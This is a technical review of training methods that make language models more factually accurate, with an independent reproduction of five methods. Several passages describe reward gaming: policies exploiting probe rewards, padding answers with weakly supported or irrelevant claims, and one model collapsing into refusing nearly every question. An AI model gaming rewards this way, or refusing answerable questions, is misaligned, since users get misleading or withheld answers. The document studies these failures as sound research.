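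A lie in this study is an answer that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, the prompt includes a log showing that an app recommended unsuitable material to children, and the assistant tells an executive that nothing unusual happened. The model has the information, so a policy that answers honestly is using that information rather than becoming more cautious. But repeating a fact from the prompt is easier than recalling one from pretraining, and Cundy and Gleave didn't test recall.

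The most developed version so far is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers worked with Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, used web search to check and label claims, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. Scoring each rewarded correction or retraction with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as it would have with Gemini.

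The system works on one claim at a time. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. For a suspect claim, the policy writes a short response that keeps, retracts or corrects it. Further probes score the retraction or correction.

The reward multiplies the probe's score by a score for legibility and another for staying on topic. If a correction gets 0.9 from the probe but 0 for staying on topic, its reward is 0. Adding the scores would still reward the correction for being accurate, so multiplying them discourages filler better.

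The full system reduced false claims by 58% compared with the original model, but most of this didn't come from the policy giving better answers on its own:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Seeing earlier corrections in its answer helps the policy avoid later errors | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions fix false claims | 13 |

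These figures also depend on generating 32 responses to each suspicious claim and keeping the one that the probes score highest. The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% when the researchers gave it the same monitoring and inserted its corrections into the answer.

The system probably relies on both knowledge the model already holds and caution. A successful correction replaces a false claim with a true one, so the model must have been able to produce the right fact, whereas a retraction only withdraws the claim. The overall reduction includes both, and the 10 points from the policy itself could come from making more true claims or fewer doubtful ones.

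Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training. The policy therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, but it can still learn to use wording that the probes score too highly. Cundy and Gleave's probe also read the original model, so freezing it isn't a complete defence. Developers need to compare probe scores with independently checked answers throughout training.

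### Rewarding what the base model can already say

Li and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, based their reward directly on facts the pretrained model can state. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the pretrained model, split them into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They combined the supported claims into a checklist, leaving out duplicates and unimportant facts.

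During training, a language model compares each new answer with the checklist. Suppose the checklist has ten facts, and an answer states six of them correctly, contradicts one and leaves out three. The two checklist rewards are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{6}{6+1+3} = 0.60, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{6}{6+1} \approx 0.86$$

An answer can also contain claims that aren't on the checklist. To cover these, Li and colleagues trained a small truthfulness model on the pretrained model's supported and refuted claims. It estimates whether each claim in the answer is true, and the average of its estimates is a third reward. Li and colleagues also added smaller reward terms for general quality, format and length.

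All the Wikipedia searches happen before reinforcement learning starts. Scoring an answer then takes about 2 seconds, compared with nearly 11 for FActScore or VeriScore when each runs its checks in parallel.

They trained Qwen2.5-14B with different combinations of these rewards. The detail score uses a target of 32 supported claims on LongWiki (a set of questions based on Wikipedia) and 64 on LongFact. The win rate is against the pretrained model.

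| Reward | LongWiki detail | LongWiki precision | LongFact detail | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0.661 | 43.5% | 0.614 | 68.5% | – |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 42.4% | 0.729 | 67.2% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 72.4% | 0.633 | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.681 | 55.2% | 0.776 | 70.4% | 94.6% |

The truthfulness reward alone made the policy much more cautious on LongWiki. Precision rose by 29 points, but the detail score fell by almost half. On LongFact, the reward raised precision without reducing detail, but the judge usually preferred the original answers.

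A baseline that relied on the model's own judgement of its claims made the model even more cautious on LongFact. Precision rose to only 71.8%, while detail fell to 0.232. Methods that use a model's confidence as a score, such as FactTune, may have the same problem, depending on how they use it.

Combining the checklist with the truthfulness model raised detail on the LongFact questions from 0.614 to 0.776, roughly the difference between 39 and 50 supported claims, and precision also rose slightly. The policy stated more true facts on questions it hadn't trained on, which is good evidence that it was using more of the knowledge it held. On the LongWiki questions, detail barely changed while precision rose by 12 points, so the main change was fewer unsupported claims.

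Some of the extra detail could still be filler. The checklist reward discourages this by giving no credit for true but irrelevant claims, but the truthfulness reward doesn't. The high win rate suggests that filler wasn't a serious problem, but it was measured against a pretrained model that had never learned to be an assistant, which is easy to beat.

The checklist can contain only facts that appeared in at least one of eight samples from the pretrained model. A fact that appears in 2% of samples has about a 15% chance of appearing in those eight, so most facts that rare are left out. The method can make a policy produce its occasional correct claims more reliably, but facts like "Volvo Buses" would almost certainly be missing from the checklist.

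## What fine-tuning for truthfulness has achieved

Since 2023, several teams have trained language models on automatic measures of accuracy. Most of their models are small by current standards, and most of their tests use biographies or short factual questions.

### Ranking a model's answers by accuracy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) introduced FactTune, a training method that needs no human labels. They used Llama-1-7B, an early open model from Meta, to generate ten biographies of each of 288 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. For each prompt, they compared every pair of answers and marked the one with the higher estimated accuracy as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs per person, so the 288 people gave up to 12,960 pairs. They trained the model on the preferences with direct preference optimization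 (DPO).

They estimated accuracy in two ways. With a reference text, they used FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. Without one, they had GPT-3.5 turn each claim into a question, which Llama-1-7B answered 20 times. Suppose the claim is about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth, and 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953. One version scores the claim by the share of the most common answer, 0.7. Another adds the squares of the shares, $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$.

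Neither formula uses the year that the biography gives. A biography with the year 1955 and one with 1953 lead to the same question, so they get the same score for it. This scoring can teach a policy to write about things it is sure of, but it doesn't directly teach the policy to choose the right year.

The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2-7B. The baseline is a model fine-tuned on sampled answers without any ranking.

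| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| FactTune with Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| FactTune with model confidence (most common answer) | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-Chat, then FactTune with Wikipedia | 20.0 | 4.4 | 11.9 | 6.2 |

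Tian and colleagues summarise their results as cutting errors by around 50% or more on biographies and over 25% on medical questions. With Wikipedia as the reference, errors fell by 57% and 52% for Llama-2, and by 43% and 39% for Llama-1. Correct claims increased in all four cases, so the reductions did not come only from making fewer claims.

On biographies, fine-tuning with the confidence score reduced Llama-1's errors by 63% but also its correct claims by 28%, as one might expect from a score that rewards safe topics. On medical questions, fine-tuning with this score reduced errors by only 15% to 19%.

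Gains were also smaller for Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained with RLHF. Even with Wikipedia as the reference, errors fell by 30% on biographies and 7% on medical questions. These results are probably a better guide to what the method would do for a finished assistant. When the researchers trained the chat model on biographies and tested it on medical questions, the number of errors hardly changed.

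FactTune with Wikipedia also hurt the style of the answers. GPT-4 judged them more fluent than the baseline's in only 33% of 100 comparisons, compared with 75% for the confidence version.

### When accurate training answers add errors

Training a model to imitate more accurate answers is simpler than ranking its own answers, but it lowered accuracy in *FLAME* by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024). (This Lin is not the lead author of *TruthfulQA*.) The researchers had Llama-2-7B write biographies with a search tool, which raised the share of correct claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. When they then trained the model to imitate these biographies without the tool, its share of correct claims fell to 35.7%, slightly below the 37.9% it reached by imitating its own unassisted biographies.

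The share of correct claims dropped to 23.5% when preference training used the search-assisted biographies as the preferred answers and the model's own as the rejected ones. The model made 34.9 errors per biography, compared with 22.0 before any training. Preference training on only the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised the share to 41.6%.

Training on the search-assisted biographies probably taught the model to guess, because they contained facts it didn't know. Schulman had predicted this for imitation, but here it also happened with preference training.

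*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) cites Gekhman et al. (2024) and Kang et al. (2024) as evidence that fine-tuning on new knowledge might encourage false answers. According to Lin et al., Kang et al. address this by teaching a model to abstain or give less detail on unfamiliar questions.

The FLAME experiment doesn't prove that unknown facts caused the errors, because the researchers didn't sort the training facts into known and unknown. In the preference training, every preferred biography came from one source and every rejected one from another, so the model could have learned some other difference between the two sets, such as the amount of obscure detail.

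Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect on short questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate correct answers from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested it without search on CRAG and three other benchmarks. On average, wrong answers rose from 53% to 75% and correct ones fell from 32% to 25%. Training on facts the model didn't know may not be the only reason. In a separate test on school mathematics, this kind of fine-tuning cut accuracy from 83% to 16%, perhaps because the model no longer worked through problems before answering.

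### Keeping answers helpful

FLAME's full recipe applies these findings to a general assistant. Many requests don't need facts, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, so a model first separates these from the factual requests. The assistant learns from human-written answers to the requests that don't need facts, and from the pretrained model's own answers to the factual ones, since those answers shouldn't contain facts that are new to the model.

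The second stage uses DPO on two sets of answer pairs, one ranked by helpfulness and one by factual precision. Lin and colleagues discard a pair from the precision set if its two answers differ too much in helpfulness, so that improving one quality doesn't worsen the other.

The recipe was tested on Llama-2-70B. The claim counts in the table are averages per biography, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of the standard recipe on 805 general tasks.

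| Model | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Average precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, shown five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | – |
| Standard recipe | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning, then accuracy pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% | 66.2% |

The model trained with FLAME made 6.5 fewer errors per biography than the one trained with the standard recipe, and was no less helpful. Its precision was still below the pretrained model's, so FLAME mainly limited the loss of precision from turning that model into an assistant. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on its own data, had the highest win rate and the most errors, so the judge evidently gave errors little weight.

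The researchers tried to improve the accuracy reward by ignoring sentences that need no fact-checking, such as "Of course". This raised the number of errors from 30.3 to 36.8 in a version of the recipe with standard fine-tuning, probably because the model that picked out these sentences made too many mistakes.

### A score that favours longer answers

FactAlign uses a version of KTO to train on labels for both whole answers and single sentences. An answer counts as good if its $F_1@100$ is above 0.75, and a sentence counts as good only if all its claims are supported. Huang and Chen repeated the training three times, with new answers each time, and mixed in general preference data, without which the model often repeated itself.

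For Google's Gemma-2B, $F_1@100$ rose from 61.7% to 86.5%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 4.4 to 5.7 out of 10. But precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. These averages imply that unsupported claims rose from about 15 to 28 per answer.

The formula for $F_1@K$ helps explain this. If an answer has $F$ supported claims out of $T$, and $F$ is below the target $K$, the score simplifies to

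$$F_1@K = \frac{2F}{T+K}$$

Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(F+p)}{T+1+K} > \frac{2F}{T+K}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p > \frac{F}{T+K}$$

The right-hand side is half the current score, so at Gemma's starting score of 61.7%, a claim raises the score if it has more than a 31% chance of being supported, even though it may well be false. Under a precision reward, the claim would need a more than 77% chance.

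The sentence labels increased precision, which was 78.4% after a single round of training with them and 73.3% after a round without them. The lower figure was also below the precision before training. General preference data alone reduced precision to 69.9%, so those data probably caused some of the drop.

Results were better for Llama-3-8B, which was already a chat model. Precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5% while the number of claims grew by only 9%, so unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 per answer. Huang and Chen's test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, but a user who wants a quick answer might not welcome the extra length.

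### Learning when to abstain

TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, scores correct answers +1, abstentions 0 and errors −1. It has one of the largest published reductions in errors. On CRAG with search, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and abstentions from about 8% to 24%.

The averages over all four benchmarks show where the reduction came from. The last row uses a binary reward that counts an abstention as an error.

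| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| TruthRL, no search | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Untrained, with search | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| TruthRL, with search | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Two-valued reward, with search | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |

Without search, the trained model mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions and gave no more correct answers than before. With search, it also answered more questions correctly, so it seems to have become better at using the retrieved text. Compared with the two-valued reward, allowing abstentions reduced correct answers by about 8 percentage points and wrong answers by 29, which is worthwhile unless errors do very little harm.

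The model seems to abstain when it should. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time. On school mathematics, it abstained on only 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

Training a model to imitate abstention worked much less well there. For a baseline called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if every sample was wrong. The resulting model abstained on 91% of the mathematics problems, although the model could solve 83% of them before this training. This supports Schulman's case for teaching abstention with a reward.

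*KnowRL* (2025) also rewards abstaining, but with a higher confidence threshold for answering. When Fan and colleagues later trained four models with it, all four gave fewer correct answers on average than before training. Their test gives no credit for abstaining, though, so it counts the correct answers a model loses by abstaining but not the wrong answers it avoids.

*FAITH* (2026) tells the model in words, such as "known", how well it seems to know the answer. The paper reports better results than five other methods on four question sets, and that words worked better than numerical estimates of uncertainty. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which reran most of the method, says FAITH produces short answers. Its usefulness for longer answers is therefore doubtful.

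### Leaving out doubtful claims

A long answer can contain both reliable and unreliable claims, so a model that refuses to answer loses the reliable ones too. In calibration-aware generation, Luo and colleagues teach a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps.

For each training example, a model reasoned about a question and answered it, and VeriScore checked each step. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step, without adding information. In a sample of 1,000 rewritten answers, average precision was 79.8%, up from 67.8%, and GPT-5 judged that 96% contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. The model then learned to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. This is still imitation, but it should avoid the problem found in FLAME because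 the facts come from the model itself.

On five benchmarks, the average $F_1@K$ rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained only 2.6 points, but it gained another 2.9 when a stronger model guided its choice of each token.

A baseline that either answered in full or abstained did far worse, scoring 24.2 for Llama, partly because the measure gives abstentions zero. The measure also favors keeping many doubtful claims. At a score of 60, removing a claim helps only if it has less than a 30% chance of being supported. The new method still improved the score, which suggests that most of the claims it removed were false.

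### Reasoning models

Many recent models have learned to reason at length before answering, often through reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared twelve models with and without such training and found that the reasoning models gave more false answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of *TruthfulQA* questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure fell from 26.4% to 8.8% after fine-tuning on reasoning written by R1.

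This comparison has several weaknesses. Four of the six groups contain models that only imitated R1's reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning. In one of the three tests, a model must choose the correct answer from two candidates. Guessing should score 50%, yet several reasoning models scored below 30%, which suggests a problem with the format of their answers or with the test. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, also did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so reasoning training doesn't always make a model less truthful.

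Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation. If a correct answer has probability $p$ and receives a reward of 1, and any other answer receives 0, most samples provide no signal when $p$ is small. In their simplified setting, the standard deviation of an update is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times its average size, or about 10 times when $p$ is 1%. The policy must also keep trying varied answers, many of them false, to find the correct one. If it always gives the same wrong answer, its reward stays at zero and training does not change it.

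These arguments explain why training may fail to remove a falsehood better than they explain why a model would start getting questions wrong that it used to get right. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. Errors on questions that a model would once have declined are simpler to explain, because a reward that gives no credit for abstaining encourages guessing, as TruthRL's two-valued version did.

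FSPO checks each sentence of the reasoning against evidence. It scores a supported sentence +1, a contradicted one −1 and a neutral one 0, then adds the average to the reward for the final answer. Normally, a correct final answer makes every sentence that led to it more likely. FSPO makes a contradicted sentence less likely even when the final answer is correct, and a supported sentence more likely even when the final answer is wrong.

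Li and Ng trained on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, truthful answers on *TruthfulQA* rose from 26.4% to 41.1%, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 77.5% to 86.2%. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on *TruthfulQA* and from 65.2% to 89.5% on mathematics, but any competent training would probably have helped a model that had not been trained as an assistant. Li and Ng also made a fairer comparison, with the same training minus the sentence scores, and FSPO did better on both tests they used for it.

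Fan and colleagues got smaller gains from FSPO on short factual questions, averaging 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points across four models. Their own method, which uses word counts from Wikipedia, raised average accuracy by 4.6 to 11.3 points across six models. Abstentions count as wrong answers in this test, so the gains can't come from abstaining more often. Some may come from learning to phrase answers in a form the grading program accepts.

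### What the gains cost

The table gives one main result for each method that has comparable figures. All of them come from the researchers who developed the method.

| Method | Model | Training signal | Reported result | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune | Llama-2-7B | Pairs ranked by Wikipedia support | Errors per biography: 6.5 to 2.8 | Less fluent answers |
| FLAME | Llama-2-70B | Separate pairs for accuracy and helpfulness | Precision on biographies: 42.3% to 47.9% | No loss of helpfulness |
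| FactAlign | Gemma-2B | Labels for answers and sentences | $F_1@100$: 61.7% to 86.5% | Nearly twice as many unsupported claims |
| TruthRL | Llama-3.1-8B with search | +1, 0 or −1 per answer | Wrong answers on CRAG: 43.5% to 19.4% | Three times as many abstentions |
| Calibration-aware generation | Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning steps labelled for reliability | Average $F_1@K$: 61.5 to 71.8 | Some useful claims may disappear |
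| FSPO | Llama-3.1-8B | Final answer plus a score per sentence | Truthful on *TruthfulQA*: 26.4% to 41.1% | No loss in mathematics |

Helpfulness drops most when accuracy is the only reward. In FLAME, training on accuracy pairs alone reduced the win rate to 40.8%, and Chen and colleagues found a similar result with their accuracy-only reward. Both teams avoided most of this loss by adding a second reward for overall answer quality.

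Shorter answers are harder to judge. With accuracy pairs alone, FLAME's biographies were about 22% shorter than the standard recipe's and contained fewer correct claims. But with the full set of rewards, the model gave a short answer about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, and still gave a detailed one about Ji Sung, a popular actor. The shorter answer was clearly better in McAndrew's case, because the standard recipe had produced a detailed biography of her with many false claims.

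Abstention is similarly ambiguous, because it is a loss only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly. With TruthRL and no search, the share of correct answers fell by about one percentage point for Llama but by about four for Qwen2.5-7B (from 22.7% to 18.6%).

### Search, scale and released models

Developers' figures for their own products are harder to interpret, because a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways. For example, OpenAI's SimpleQA figures show that GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes fewer errors than o4-mini, but the two models may also differ in pretraining data and size, so it is unclear from these figures whether a reward for truthfulness caused the change.

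Search can also hide the effect of a reward. In the TruthRL experiments, search alone raised Llama's correct answers by 5.6 percentage points and didn't reduce its wrong ones. Training with search then raised correct answers by another 6.7 points and cut wrong ones by 35 points. A developer who added both at once and published only the final result would report a 12-point gain in correct answers, nearly half of it from search.

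Differences between models can also be much larger than the gains from fine-tuning. In Huang and Chen's tests, FactAlign raised Llama-3-8B's FActScore from 55.0 to 62.8, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.0 without it. Model size doesn't fully explain these differences, because Llama-2-70B-Chat scored only 59.1 despite being almost nine times as large as Llama-3-8B.

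## Checking whether a reported gain is real

Most published gains in factual accuracy were reported by the teams that developed the methods, and each team chose its own models, questions and judges. In October 2026, Pratuat Amatya and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which they describe as the first independent reproduction of five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO (their name for the three-term reward of Chen and colleagues).

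Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each of the five methods in its original set-up, using the released code, data and models where these existed. They then used each method to train the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the results with the same judge and claim checker, because no base model or test set appears in all five papers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* describes a similar variety among methods that query an unchanged model several times and combine the results.

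### Each method in its own set-up

None of the five methods reproduced in full.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Precision on biographies | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| FLAME | Win rate against the standard recipe | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in $F_1@100$, in points | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA score | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
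| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH, without its last stage | Average gain in precision, in points | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME was again more accurate than the standard recipe, by 2.6 points on biographies compared with 5.6 in the original study. But it was clearly less helpful, whereas Lin and colleagues reported no loss of helpfulness. Two substitutions may explain some of these differences. The original reward models weren't available, so a fine-tuned 70B model ranked its own answers for helpfulness, and a newer GPT-4 model replaced the retired judge.

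The released FactAlign model beat the model it started from by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2) and made 19% fewer unsupported claims. The retrained version got worse, but Amatya and colleagues had left out the general preference data used in the original. The FactAlign paper also found no gain without those data.

KnowRL's released code uses a learning rate ten times the one in its paper. Every run with that setting, or without the initial supervised stage, ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions. Refusals stayed near 0.2% in the run that used the paper's learning rate and the supervised stage. But its average reward was only −0.64, and always refusing would have earned more, since an abstention earns +1 and the penalty for bad formatting is at most 1. The run seems to have avoided the collapse because training didn't reach the higher-reward strategy of always refusing.

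FAITH's last stage corrects answers using retrieved documents. The published system gained about ten points with that stage and 1.2 without it, so most of its gain came from retrieval.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about the discrepancies they found. Only FAITH's developers had replied by the time of writing. They supplied missing training data for the last stage and confirmed that they had lost one of its configuration files. None of the teams appears to have published a response.

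### One model, one judge, one checker

For short answers, the shared test used 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 *TruthfulQA* questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. For long answers, it used 495 biography prompts and 253 general requests for facts, called Alpaca-Fact. VeriScore checked the claims against web search results. The table gives some of the results, and its last column counts 20 supported claims as a full answer and leaves out irrelevant claims.

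| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: correct when it answers | *TruthfulQA*: correct | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Biographies: $F_1@20$, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 18.1% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 21.5% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 17.1% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
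| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 8.9% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

After correction for the number of comparisons, only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's. The first, FAITH's precision on biographies after relevance filtering, is an artefact of one-word answers. The second, FactGRPO's filtered $F_1$ on biographies, was higher by 0.017, but this gain stops being significant if a full answer is defined as 23 supported claims instead of 20.

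FactGRPO and FAITH also did much worse than the untrained model on *TruthfulQA*. The supervised stage caused almost all of that loss. After that stage and before any reinforcement learning, the two models answered 23.6% and 16.5% of the questions correctly. Someone who compared only the untrained and final models might have blamed the rewards.

### Count the abstentions

FLAME's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but its overall accuracy slipped from 3.4% to 3.2%. The untrained model got 34 of its 188 attempts right, and FLAME got 32 of 149. FLAME therefore showed no more knowledge than before, but it gave 37 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer correct ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile for many uses, provided that the developer describes the improvement as caution.

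KnowRL's released model is a more extreme case. In the reproduction, its SimpleQA score nearly tripled, from 2.0% to 5.7%, while its correct answers on 500 questions fell from nine to two. The score rose because it counts only the questions the model answered, and refusals increased from 10% to 93%. The new score is based on only 35 answers, so getting one more right would have raised it to 8.6%.

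FactGRPO gave 52 correct answers per 1,000 questions instead of 34, but it also abstained about half as often, and its wrong answers rose from 154 to 534.

### Count the claims

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies in the table, but its answers average only 0.4 supported claims. Its supervised stage trains on short reference answers, which cut the average biography from 274 words to three. Answers that short would suit trivia questions, but FAITH's developers present it as a general method.

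The precision of very short answers also depends on how researchers score answers that contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues scored them as zero, which gave FAITH a precision of 10.1% on Alpaca-Fact. Leaving them out would raise the figure to 78.1%, so the same set of answers could rank last or first depending on the scoring rule.

Training on ranked pairs can also teach a policy to write less, because the more accurate answers tend to be shorter. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues trained their DPO baseline only on pairs of answers with similar lengths. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* takes the same precaution, with a maximum length difference of 10%.

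### Remove the filler

VeriScore gives credit for irrelevant claims, so Amatya and colleagues had a language model label those claims and then rescored the answers without them. For models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact.

One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. A model trained with FactGRPO replied that it might not know of him, explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 on the reward's accuracy term. A plain "I don't know" would have scored 0 because it contains no claims.

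The researchers had mistakenly trained that model without the relevance term. They repeated the training with the term and found no measurable benefit. The term is worth at most 0.1, so it could not have outweighed the 0.93 for the answer about garden designers.

The reward gives credit for filler, but training may not have produced much of it. On biographies, filtering removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from FactGRPO's answers and 1.4 from the untrained model's. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed 4.4 and 4.0, respectively. Showing that a reward causes filler requires comparing the trained model with the untrained one, since ordinary answers also contain irrelevant facts.

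### Change the evidence and the judge

When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points. The untrained model dropped from 35.1% to 14.0%. The articles supported two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, so most of the drop is due to information missing from Wikipedia.

The ranking of the methods also changed. FactGRPO's precision was slightly lower than the untrained model's with web search as the evidence source, but significantly higher with Wikipedia. The overall finding that these methods barely help therefore depends partly on which evidence source is used.

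Other scoring choices have large effects. The untrained model's $F_1@K$ on the same biographies was 0.44 with a target of 5 supported claims and 0.33 with a target of 29. Using a newly generated version of the LongFact test shifted FactAlign's scores by about 19 points with no change to the model. Replacing GPT-4o with an open judge changed up to a third of the grades on *TruthfulQA*, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did far worse than the untrained model.

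*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found that whether a method appears to help can depend on the judge. The study tested methods that adjust a model's output as it writes, without retraining the model. One used a small trained add-on to alter the model's word probabilities. A Llama judge scored this method one point above ordinary output, but three points below when given different instructions. A Qwen judge scored it 21 points below.

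### Check the checker by hand

Amatya and colleagues also had two members of their own team check 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. On the 261 claims that both labelled for web support, they agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Both judged that 24 of the 300, such as bare song titles, weren't really claims.

Where the two annotators gave the same verdict, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so VeriScore probably underestimates precision. FActScore's ChatGPT checker overestimated it.

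The relevance filter had a similar weakness. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The 55% may be too high, because annotators had instructions to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore an upper limit on the effect of filler.

The sample contained equal numbers of claims from each combination of automatic labels, so these percentages don't apply directly to all claims.

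### Rule out chance and cheaper explanations

Automatic scoring is noisy even when the model hasn't changed. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. In the FactAlign tests, scores differed by 1.5 points when one model was scored twice on 64 prompts.

Small tests can exaggerate a gain. In Sun's study, having Llama-3-8B criticise and revise its own answers raised its *TruthfulQA* score by 12 points on 100 questions but by only 3.1 on all 817. The trained add-on gained one point on the small set and lost two on the full one, but neither change was distinguishable from chance.

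That add-on had gained 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with the test. Sun attributes the gain to the overlap, which is plausible because a model can memorise test answers. But in a separate experiment with the same 27% overlap, the score fell by 1.5 points, so some of the original gain may have been luck.

A gain also needs comparing with what simple changes to sampling or the prompt can achieve. Sampling slightly more randomly did about as well as the add-on. Asking Llama-3-8B to reason before answering raised its *TruthfulQA* score from 61% to 73%, which would make a five-point gain from training less impressive. The same prompt did not help Qwen2.5-7B on that test.

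### What the reproduction leaves open

In the shared test, Amatya and colleagues trained on a much smaller scale than most of the original teams. They used adapters, which add a small number of trainable parameters and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They also trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

FactGRPO had 400 training steps instead of about 3,700. Its average reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72, so the policy had hardly begun to optimise it. This run therefore doesn't refute the 23-point gain that Chen and colleagues reported.

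The short training doesn't fully explain the discrepancy. In the original work, the supervised stage alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. In the reproduction, which used the same 3,000 training prompts and answers, precision went from 35.1% to 35.3%. The same untrained model also scored about nine points higher in the reproduction, so the two tests evidently differ in difficulty or strictness. The cause of the discrepancy will remain unclear until someone repeats the full training and scores the result with both tests.

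FLAME had a different disadvantage in the shared test. The method is meant to train a model on its own answers, but the researchers reused answers from Llama-2-70B to train the 8B model.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour format, length or brevity over accuracy. The answer about Diego Suarez supports this for FactGRPO. The lack of improvement on the benchmarks is weaker evidence, because training barely raised several policies' scores on their own rewards, so the results can't show what a larger increase would do. The FLAME model's answers even scored slightly lower on FLAME's own factual reward than the untrained model's.

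Tests of this size can also miss small improvements. Sun estimates that a comparison on all 817 *TruthfulQA* questions can reliably detect a difference of about 4.8 points or more. The reproduction could easily have missed a real gain of two points, though it would have detected a gain of twenty.

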